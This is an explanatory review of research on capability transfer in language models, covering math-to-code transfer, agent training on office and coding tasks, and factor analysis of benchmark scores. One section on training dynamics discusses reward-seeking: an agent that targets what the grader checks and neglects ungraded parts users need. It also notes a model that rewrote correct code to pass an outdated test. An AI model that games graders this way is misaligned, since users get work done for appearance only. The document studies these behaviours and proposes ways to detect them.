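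The first of those averages combines two opposite changes. After training on competition mathematics, the base model's score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP, another set of short programming exercises. A general loss of programming skill would not have raised the HumanEval score. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples while the HumanEval prompts had none, so the model may have become worse at using examples in a prompt.

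Code training improved the instruction-tuned model's scores from 69% to 72% on MATH500 and from 10% to 18% on puzzles about liars, but it made the base model worse at both. Li and colleagues found that it had made the base model's answers to questions outside coding so rigid that the scoring program often couldn't extract them. Yet the base model's score on Zebra puzzles, which involve filling in a grid from clues, rose from 0.3% to 31.2%. The instruction-tuned model scored 31.5% on these before any code training, so the base model had probably failed mostly because of how it presented its answers.

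### From structured problems to law and medicine

Mathematics and code both require exact steps that lead to a definite result. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether improvement in them carries over to subjects that depend more on knowledge and interpretation. It compared 18 released models with the versions they started from, using 16 benchmarks. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains a model was trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One gained 30 points in the domain it was trained on and lost 23 elsewhere, while another lost 26 points in its own domain.

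Because those models also differed in their data and training methods, Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems, and a third on questions from other knowledge-based subjects. Mathematics training helped with code more consistently than code training helped with mathematics. After either kind of training, scores fell on the group of tests that covered law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

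The third copy improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the skills needed for structured problems. That conclusion seems premature. The copy did not improve in its own domain, so its results are not evidence of what improvement there would lead to. It may have improved at mathematics simply because it practised writing out its reasoning.

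The results on transfer from mathematics to code are more consistent. *Magistral* (2025) reports that training a 24-billion-parameter model only on mathematics added 15.6 points on code, which is 78% of the gain from training on code itself. Training only on code added 17.5 points on mathematics, or 58% of the gain from training on mathematics. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also found that mathematics training improved coding in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and that later training on code barely lowered their mathematics performance.

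There are two explanations for the gain. *AceReason-Nemotron* attributes it mainly to programming problems that contain algebra, counting or other mathematics. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) argues that training leaves knowledge and basic skills such as arithmetic largely unchanged, but makes the model better at using them, for example by planning and checking its work. If shared content were the whole explanation, mathematics training should barely help with programming tasks that involve no mathematics. If the model had mainly learned to plan and check, it should also have become more careful with legal questions. That fits badly with the results of Hu and colleagues, unless the model also lacked the legal knowledge.

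### Rewarding answers and imitating solutions

A developer can also train a model to reproduce worked solutions, usually ones written by a stronger model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this imitation with reinforcement learning by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. On the 2024 AIME, the base model scored 13%, the copy that imitated long worked solutions scored 52%, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 56%. The two copies differed much more on other tests. On LiveCodeBench, the base model's 30% fell to 22% after imitation and rose to 41% after reinforcement learning. On a test of following instructions, the base model's 69% fell to 42% after imitation and was 70% after reinforcement learning.

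The likely reason is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already tends to write, so it changes the model less. Imitation pulls the model towards another writer's habits, including habits that don't suit other tasks. Huan and colleagues found that the imitating copies' word choices had moved much further from the base model's, which supports this explanation. But imitation did not prevent all transfer. On a planning test, the same imitating copy scored 69%, compared with 11% for the base model and 65% for the other copy.

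In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of training that taught a model a habit unsuited to another task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on worked counterexamples to mathematical statements, all of which were false. The model stopped recognising true statements, and its success rate on true theorems fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid counterexamples then raised that rate to about 65%, even though the training statements were still all false.

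How far training carries over also depends on whose solutions a model imitates. *ROSS* (2026) found that a model's scores on code and instruction-following rose when it imitated its own correct mathematics solutions. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models answered questions about code or science and learned from a teacher model's corrections. They improved at mathematics without seeing a mathematics question, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. In such experiments, an off-diagonal cell may reflect what the teacher knew rather than what the student learned from the training domain.

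### Bringing out old skills or learning new ones

Many researchers think reinforcement learning mostly elicits skills a model acquired in pretraining. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and training raises this to 50%. The model is now 25 times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but the base model already had a better than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

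*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) discusses experiments by Yue and colleagues in which base models often caught up with their trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a small example in which training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three points. Cheng and colleagues cite results in which rewarding randomly chosen or incorrect answers made Qwen models substantially better at mathematics, while models from other families benefited much less. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the Qwen models must already have had the skill.

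Other results are harder to explain as elicitation. Cheng and colleagues found that the trained models kept an advantage over the base models on Zebra puzzles even with many attempts, although on AIME problems the 7-billion-parameter base model matched a version trained on all six domains at 64 attempts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at different stages. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model increased both first-attempt success and success within 32 attempts on school mathematics. When the model had imitated worked solutions first, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success but lowered success within 32 attempts. Some of the evidence for elicitation may therefore come from the usual practice of training models on worked solutions before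 reinforcement learning.

Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. The experiment used two simple operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit, and the test problems combined two to four operations. One version of Qwen3-1.7B could do each operation perfectly but solved none of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning didn't help, because the model never produced a correct answer to reward. After 100 worked examples of combined problems, 6% of its attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. The share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts also rose, from 18% to 48%, so reinforcement learning did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

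Tests before training can help tell the cases apart. If a base model solves a problem once in a few hundred attempts, and its working is sound, later improvement probably comes from elicitation. If it never succeeds but can do every step separately, or can finish a solution when given the beginning, it still has to learn to combine its skills. If it also fails at the steps, it probably lacks a skill altogether. None of these tests is conclusive. For example, some of Qu's models used the second operation correctly within longer solutions but failed almost every time when asked to do it alone.

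A stronger test would change the pretraining. Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning, and found that this increased the later gain from reinforcement learning on competition problems much more than making the model four times as large did. This supports the view that pretraining matters, but the evidence covers only mathematics. To test transfer, researchers could pretrain two models on the same text, adding many logic puzzles for one of them, and then train both on mathematics. If only the model pretrained on the puzzles improved at logic, the mathematics training was probably bringing out what it had learned from them.

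Training on one capability bootstraps a second only if the model lacked the second at the start. If mathematics training merely elicits a coding skill the model already had, a better prompt or more attempts might have revealed that skill earlier, and the evaluator underestimated the original model. The resulting gain in reliability can still be important for a job with many steps.

### Learning to use feedback

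Learning from feedback is one skill that carried over, and it could help a model gain others. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model that had access to the correct answer. Gemma tried a solution, received a comment and tried again, for up to four turns.

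They then gave the student programming problems from LiveCodeBench and feedback based on the results of running its code. Its first answers were about as good as before the training, but over ten turns it improved more than a model that had practised mathematics without conversation. Training on code also made a student better at using feedback on mathematics. In another test, the teacher revealed each mathematics problem a piece at a time. The student solved 69.9% of them, compared with 62.7% before training and 63.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

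This is the closest of these results to a bootstrapping capability, because a model that uses corrections well can do tasks it fails alone, in a domain where it has had no such practice. A benchmark that allows only one answer would not have measured this. But the model's weights do not change during the conversation, so it keeps what it has learned only while the conversation, or a record of it, is available. It also needs good feedback, which in these experiments came from a teacher with the right answer or from running the code.

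### What small models can show

Nearly all these models are small. Most have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest have 32 and 35 billion. Leading developers' models are probably many times larger, though developers rarely publish the sizes. The training runs are small too, often using only a few thousand problems. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which much longer reinforcement learning led a model to strategies that its base version did not find even after many attempts.

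Experiments have produced mixed results on how transfer changes with model size. Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but on AIME problems the larger base model never matched its trained version, which suggests that it had more to learn from training. Hu and colleagues found that gains within the training domain grew faster with size than gains outside it. *Magistral* reports large transfer between mathematics and code in one of the bigger models, but its data and tests differed from those in the other studies.

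Many of the experiments also use models from the Qwen family, which were pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A transfer table for one model is therefore a poor guide to how training will transfer in another, even when the training data are the same.

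Another difference is that developers have already trained leading models on many domains. More mathematics training might add little to these models' coding if earlier training has brought out most of the skills the two share, but it might add more if larger models can combine skills that small ones cannot. A developer could test this by filling in the table for a leading model, starting from the version before post-training, though each row would need its own training run. All these experiments also use fairly short questions, and agents that work for hours may carry over different skills, such as recovering from their own mistakes.

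## How far training agents on one kind of work carries over

An agent on a long task has to work out much of the goal and find much of the information for itself, whereas an algebra question comes with a clear goal and nearly all the information needed to answer it. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe four skills that they think long tasks share, whatever the subject. They illustrate these skills with the example of a manager who asks an agent to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew, renegotiate or cancel.

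The agent has to choose its next goal. Converting every contract to a monthly cost would hide that one annual contract renews automatically next week. It also has to keep track of the state of the work. If it notices that most of a tool's activity comes from automated accounts but then counts only human logins, a heavily used tool will look idle. It has to keep to the original aim, because cancelling a cheap, rarely used tool might close the budget gap but break another tool that the company wants to keep. It also has to check its results against the right evidence, because a spending list based on the finance department's workbook can be consistent and still leave out subscriptions that staff pay for with individual cards.

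Ritchie and colleagues mapped one office task that an agent had completed and counted 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep. Fixing a bug in a large program can involve a similar tree of goals. An agent that gets better at managing these goals in one kind of work might therefore do better in the other, even if it learns no new facts about that other kind of work.

### From office work to software

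In August 2026, Ritchie and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters. They trained it on 363 tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, web research, calendars and other office services, but no software engineering. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. Because the model rarely got far enough on its own to earn a reward, they first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task and a reward equal to the share of the task's requirements the model met.

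Partial credit is useful because long tasks are easy to fail. If a model completes a task in 10% of its attempts, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time. The model will learn nothing from those attempts if only complete successes count, but with partial credit it can still learn from the ones that earned more credit.

The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed on its first attempt. SWE-Bench Pro consists of 731 problems from real software projects.

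| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks not used in training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 |

The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to about 42 problems. The trained model solved 77 that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. These counts may be slightly off, because the researchers analysed 12 newly solved office tasks, but the trained model's score of 27.5% on 40 tasks means it solved only 11. Even so, a split of 77 to 35 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

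The researchers compared the two models' records on the newly solved tasks to find out what had changed. Claude Opus 4.8 traced each failure to the point where the original model had gone wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the records. In one office task, every course in a student's timetable had to be at second-year level. The original model noted the rule and rejected a statistics course that broke it, but added the same course later while repairing an overloaded semester. The trained model followed the rule throughout. In a programming task, the original model correctly wrote code that preserved line endings, then changed it to satisfy an outdated test, while the trained model kept the correct code.

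Such examples can't show how common the improvements were, because they come only from tasks where the original model failed and the trained one succeeded. Measurements from all 731 software problems are better evidence. After training, the model ran a standard test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. The share of its reading that was repeated fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and its solutions added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Ritchie and colleagues had no similar measure of whether the model held to its original aim, so the examples are the only evidence for that skill.

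A small change in behaviour would be enough to produce the higher score, because errors accumulate over a long task. If a problem had 30 independent steps, raising the success rate of each from about 94.9% to 95.6% would raise the overall rate from 20.5% to 26.3%. A slight improvement in a skill that the agent uses at every step can therefore noticeably raise its score in a subject it has not practised.

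### What the office experiment leaves open

The published scores compare Qwen before both stages of training with Qwen after both, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from imitating Kimi K2.6. The attempts Qwen imitated were all at office tasks, but they could still have taught it general habits that Kimi had learned from its own training on code, such as running a check before finishing. This is a serious possibility because some of the smaller models in the previous section improved at mathematics by learning from a teacher's corrections on other subjects. A score for Qwen after imitation alone would help to settle the question.

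Ritchie and colleagues also did not train a copy of the model on short office tasks with the same tools, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the length of the tasks. The model may have become more persistent, or better at following instructions and using tools, and they acknowledge that such changes could explain part of the result. They did not compare office training with an equal amount of software training either, so nobody knows how efficient the indirect route is. They also trained only one model, and did so only once.

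The model gained less on BFCL-V4, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly, than on software problems, even though the office tasks constantly required function calls. This counts against the idea that the model mainly got better at using tools, but only weakly, since the two tests differ in difficulty and the model started with a much higher score on BFCL-V4.

All the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in showing that training tasks are useful beyond their own subject. A group without that interest could repeat the experiment with the missing controls, although long tasks are expensive to write and train on.

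### From coding tasks to other coding tasks

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a second Surge AI experiment, from October 2026. It used only reinforcement learning, without imitation, to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model. The small training set had 1,000 tasks that required changing an existing program and 700 that required producing something else at the command line. The agent could not see the checks that decided its reward. It earned credit for each requirement it met, but got nothing if it broke a part of the program that the tests protected.

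The model's scores rose on all six benchmarks, four of which came out after the team had collected its training tasks. On DeepSWE, where the task is to add features to existing programs, the score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it rose from 67.4% to 82.0% with a scaffold that the model had not used in training. The agent also completed five of the 20 projects in SWE-Marathon, up from one before training. Agents get up to ten hours for each of those projects, far longer than for any task in the training set.

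Together, these gains are too large to be chance, but each of the trained model's scores comes from a single run, and 20 projects are too few on their own to establish an improvement. The untrained model scored 31.0% on the public DeepSWE leaderboard and 26.5% when Mehta and colleagues ran it themselves with the same scaffold, which gives an idea of how much scores vary.

When the original model failed, it had usually come close. Half of its failed attempts at DeepSWE passed at least 86% of the tests of the requested feature. In one case, it built almost everything in a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, and all 16 tests that used them failed. The trained model put them where the instructions required. Training also made the model better at finding ways to check its work. When it had to write a program to decompress files and had no compressed files to test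 it on, it wrote a compressor first, then checked that a file came through both programs unchanged.

That skill could help in many fields, because an agent that can create its own tests depends less on someone else's. The benchmarks, however, consist entirely of coding and command-line work. They include problems from science, security and media, but the agent solves all of them by typing commands and writing files, and hidden checks test whether it succeeded. The experiment is therefore evidence that the training transfers to new projects, new scaffolds and longer tasks, but it does not show whether a model trained on code would get better at office work.

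Testing the finished models of developers who train coding agents on a large scale is rarely a good way to find transfer in that direction. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows why. Xiaomi raised the share of code in the later stages of pretraining, then trained separate specialist models for different domains and had one model learn from all of them. The finished model fixes 73.4% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. If it is also good at searching the web, that skill may come from a different specialist. To isolate the effect of coding, Xiaomi would have to test the coding specialist on other work before and after that specialist's training.

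### Which parts of a coding task carry over

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HYBRID-GYM*, studied what makes training on one coding task help with another by breaking agents' work into parts. Agents that fix bugs, write tests or build libraries all spend much of their time searching through files, often with the same few commands. The researchers therefore designed four simpler tasks: finding a function from a description of what it does, finding the code responsible for a reported bug, finding everything that a given function calls, and rewriting a deleted function. They trained models to imitate stronger models' successful attempts at these tasks.

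The table shows the percentage of problems solved by a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the simpler tasks, and by copies trained on two existing collections of bug-fixing tasks, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym.

| Trained on | Fixing faults | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Fixing faults (SWE-Gym) | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| Fixing faults (R2E-Gym) | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
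| The four simpler tasks | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

Training on faults made the model much better at fixing them but worse at writing tests, even though the same programmer might do both jobs in one afternoon. Training on a third collection of faults slightly improved test-writing, so this failure of transfer isn't inevitable. The simpler tasks helped with fixing faults, writing tests and building libraries, though none of them requires an agent to do any of these.

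Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 examples of finding the relevant functions raised its fault-fixing score from 1.8% to 12.8%, while training it on 491 examples of fixing faults raised the score to 10.6%. Finding the right code was apparently the model's main difficulty, and practising that part alone helped at least as much as practising the whole task.

Xie and colleagues then changed one feature of the training at a time. These comparisons used a set of relatively easy faults, so small differences mean little, but several were large:

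- Writing short programs, of the kind in LiveCodeBench, did not carry over to fixing faults in large projects. Putting each exercise inside an otherwise empty project, so that the agent used the same tools, didn't help.
- Finding functions stopped being useful when the agent described its findings in a message instead of writing them into a file.
- Longer attempts taught more than the same number of short ones.
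- Examples from 500 different projects worked better than the same number from seven. Examples from the very projects in the test gave no special advantage.

The previous section described strong transfer from mathematics to short programming problems, but that transfer may stop well before real software work. A high score on such problems gives evaluators little evidence about whether a model can work in a large project.

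The finding about messages suggests the opposite. An agent can find the right function but be unable to change it because it has not practised editing files. Similarly, models trained to imitate o3-mini, which often wrote its reasoning in one turn and acted in the next, learned to write reasoning without ever using a tool. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed, o3-mini's same attempts became useful training data. Some of what looks like a general ability to carry out tasks may therefore be familiarity with a particular way of giving commands.

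Length and variety may matter outside coding too. In a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, discussed by Ritchie and colleagues, agents kept more of their skill in new domains if they had trained in environments that returned richer information and required longer sequences of actions. Realism and superficial similarity to the new domain mattered less. The study covered only four environments, and the researchers deliberately varied only the richness of the information, so the role of length could be a coincidence.

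Models may be able to learn some long-task skills without training on long tasks. Mehta and colleagues report earlier work in which Surge AI trained a model on single requests that each contained many constraints. On the part of a test that measures how well a model retains instructions over a conversation, its score rose by 22.1 points, the largest gain on any part. Keeping to an original aim may depend largely on attending to every instruction, which a model can practise in a single reply.

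### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Reinforcement learning makes a model repeat whatever its better attempts had in common. One can describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form, where each attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward and nothing else changes, it reads

change in average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

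Here "Cov" is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose an agent checks its work in 20% of attempts, and earns an average reward of 0.6 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. The average reward across all attempts is 0.44. After one round, the agent checks its work in 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.44, or about 27%, of attempts.

A trait can spread in this way without causing any success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this with a very simple artificial agent whose reward depended on the quality of its actions, which were given a trait merely correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, as the equation predicted. The same could be true of some changes in the office experiment. For example, the trained model's shorter solutions may have accompanied better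 planning without helping the model succeed.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

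Suppose a developer gives an agent 1,000 practice attempts. If all of them use one spreadsheet program, a trick that works only in that program gets as much practice as the habit of checking results. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 programs, each program's own trick gets at most ten attempts, while the habit can still get 1,000. The habit then has a large advantage, provided that practising it in one program strengthens it in the others.

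That condition is important in *Physics of RL*, a post that works through a related toy model. In the model, a general strategy wins if it gives better average results than local tricks at the start of training and carries over between environments at least as well as they do. Such a strategy can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. The model assumes that each attempt uses only the general strategy or only local tricks, and that getting better at local tricks does not improve the general strategy. *Physics of RL* calls these assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments with small language models to test them.

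The general strategy in that post is reward-seeking, in which a model habitually thinks about how to get a high reward and acts on it. Apollo Research's prediction covers this strategy too. Unlike a trick for one spreadsheet program, asking what the grader will look for is useful in every training task, and so is checking one's work. If both habits lead to the same answers in training, the score can't show which one the agent learned, and the hidden checks in the Surge AI coding tasks could reward either. The two would produce different work in a task where the grader overlooks something the user needs. An evaluator could build such tasks and see whether the agent still does the part that isn't graded.

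Varied training doesn't guarantee a single general strategy either. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that switches between objectives. If a model can easily tell the environments apart, it may learn a separate policy for each, or it may keep replacing one strategy with another. An agent could then be careful with code but careless with spreadsheets. Learning general strategies may also have a drawback. A derivation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that training can make a model abandon correct methods because they are less general than its usual ones, and some of the abandoned methods might be the best way to do an unusual job.

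Xie and colleagues compared models trained on 500 projects with models trained on seven, and their results are consistent with the prediction about variety. But the models learned by imitation, so the results do not test a theory of reinforcement learning. A proper test would keep the number of attempts fixed, vary the number of environments, and measure how often the agent used a particular strategy in an environment it had never seen.

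### How much of this is broad agency

Most of these results show transfer between similar computer tasks. The agents moved from one software project to another, or from searching code to changing it. They still acted in the same basic ways, with precise instructions and automatic grading. The office experiment is the best evidence of wider transfer, because spreadsheets and calendars contain little that would help a programmer. But even there, both jobs consisted of reading files, issuing commands and satisfying a list of checkable requirements. Neither required the agent to interpret a vague request, wait a week for a reply or persuade a colleague to help.

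It is also unclear how many of the abilities were new. The original Qwen model already solved about a fifth of the software problems, and the tests did not measure how many more it would have solved with repeated attempts. The other model went from completing none of the 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 to completing five, which looks more like a new ability but is not conclusive, because an agent with a 2% chance at each task would complete none of them about a quarter of the time. The gains could come largely from using existing knowledge more reliably, and both Surge AI teams favour explanations of that kind.

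Greater reliability would still add to an agent's broad agency. To find out how far the improvement extends, researchers could train one copy of a model on long office tasks and another on short ones, with the same tools and amount of computing power. They could then ask both to organise an event by email, with a vague brief and a guest speaker who cancels halfway through. If the first copy did better on both this task and software, that would be much stronger evidence that training on long tasks had made it a more capable agent in general.

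## Whether capabilities rise together

Training experiments can show how training one skill affects others, but they are expensive, and most so far have used small models. Benchmark scores already exist for hundreds of models, including the leading ones. If skill at programming or research leads to other capabilities, models that are better at either should also score higher on other benchmarks. They do, but models that are good at one thing tend to be good at nearly everything, so it is hard to tell which skill, if any, leads to the others.

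### How factor analysis works

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, contributed to performance on all of them. Factor analysis grew out of this idea, and researchers apply it to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

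The method starts from correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in exact proportion, and 0 means that one set is no help in predicting the other with a straight line. Ten benchmarks have 45 correlations between them, and factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce them all. With one hidden quantity, *G*, the assumption is

score on benchmark *j* = λ_*j* × *G* + remainder_*j*

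where the average model has a score of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The number λ_*j*, called a loading, is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. Its square is the share of the differences in scores (the variance) that the factor accounts for. A loading of 0.9 gives 81%, and the other 19% comes from skills specific to that benchmark and from chance.

If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.63. The software searches for the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. If one factor can't reproduce those correlations, the researcher adds another and usually keeps it only if it is larger than the factors found in random numbers.

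Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. With five unrelated benchmarks, the largest component would account for about 20% of the variance, or somewhat more by chance in a small sample.

### One large factor

In recent analyses, a single factor or component explains 75–90% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores, compared with the usual 40–60% in tests of people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. One model can appear several times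 with different reasoning settings. The largest component explained 79% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a figure of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks, taking two benchmarks at a time. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

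Researchers find different numbers of smaller factors beside the large one, partly because they use different rules for deciding which factors to keep. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks, but he kept only one under his own rule.

Some pairs of benchmarks hardly correlate. In Krakauer's data, the correlation between HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, was only 0.04. This doesn't conflict with the 90% figure, because MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks behind it. The low correlation is also weak evidence that the skills are independent, because Krakauer required only five models in common to include a pair of benchmarks. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

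Haznitrama and colleagues found another possible exception in Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle from human intelligence testing. Across ten models, scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with average scores on standard benchmarks. A narrow visual skill may therefore be a poor predictor of general performance, though ten models are too few to be sure.

Krakauer looked for specialised abilities by subtracting the general component from the scores. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rose together afterwards, as did school arithmetic and programming, but most other pairs had negative correlations. He interprets this as specialisation that the general component had hidden. However, the subtraction tends to create negative correlations by itself. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, as these did, each model's five remainders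 must add up to about zero. A model that is above average on one remainder must therefore be below average on others, which makes the average correlation about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found. The two positive pairs are better evidence of specialisation, but they come from only 19 models.

### Old and new models in the same table

A large factor can also appear because the table covers several years of progress. Suppose half the models are old and half are new. The old ones average 30% on both a law test and a coding test, and the new ones average 70% on both. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points.

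In the combined table, each test has a variance of 500, of which 100 comes from differences within the groups and 400 from the gap between them. The gap also gives the two tests a covariance of 400. Their correlation is therefore 400/500, or 0.8, even though law and coding scores are uncorrelated among models of the same age.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. Its scores on one measure run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

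Researchers can reduce the effect by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing only the differences from the prediction. When Krakauer did this, the largest component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for that drop included zero, but when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 percentage points.

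A strong factor therefore remains among models of similar age. One likely reason is that companies release large and small models at the same time, and the large ones are better at most things. Adjusting for age also removes real progress, since newer models have better data and training methods. The adjustment helps show what a benchmark measures besides a model's age, but a low adjusted correlation does not mean that the original improvement wasn't real.

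### Epoch AI's index and its second dimension

If one factor accounts for so much, a single number can summarise a model fairly well. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, including some that particular models never took. It uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

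where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The software estimates all three quantities together from the available scores. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

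A gain of ten points is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability* objects that the size of the intervals comes from the statistical assumptions, as it does with IQ. The objection matters most for measuring acceleration, as METR did with Anthropic's version of the index, and less for ranking two models.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. But Epoch AI rescales each of these indexes to match the general one, so they can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering.

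Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the largest component explained only about half the variance in benchmark scores, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included video, computer use and a factory-building game. A second component, which captures differences the first leaves out, was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to agent tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named it "Claudiness".

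The author considers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, each ability needs its own work, but developers do all the work at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same under both explanations. The second component slightly favours the contingent one, because Anthropic's focus on agents that write code did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

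This is also mild evidence against the idea that training a model to be a good agent gives it every other skill. It provides little evidence about agents that gain capabilities by building tools or better models, because the scores in a benchmark table usually come from testing each model by itself. If a model helps train a better successor, the gain appears in the successor's scores. The table then shows a new model that is better at everything, as it would if people had done all the research.

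### Why correlation does not establish bootstrapping

Suppose programming and chemistry each have a loading of 0.9 on a shared factor and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If a model is one standard deviation above average at programming, the best guess is that it is 0.81 standard deviations above average at chemistry.

Now suppose a developer trains one model on programming and raises its programming score by one standard deviation without changing the shared factor. Its chemistry score does not rise, although one might expect a rise of 0.81 standard deviations from the correlation. If the developer instead raised the shared factor by one standard deviation, perhaps by using more computing power in pretraining, both scores would rise by 0.9 standard deviations. In terms of the causal definition, making a model good at programming does not raise the probability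 that it is good at chemistry, even though finding that it is good at programming does raise that probability.

A training experiment might solve this problem, but testing more finished models would not, because a thousand models could follow this pattern as easily as twenty.

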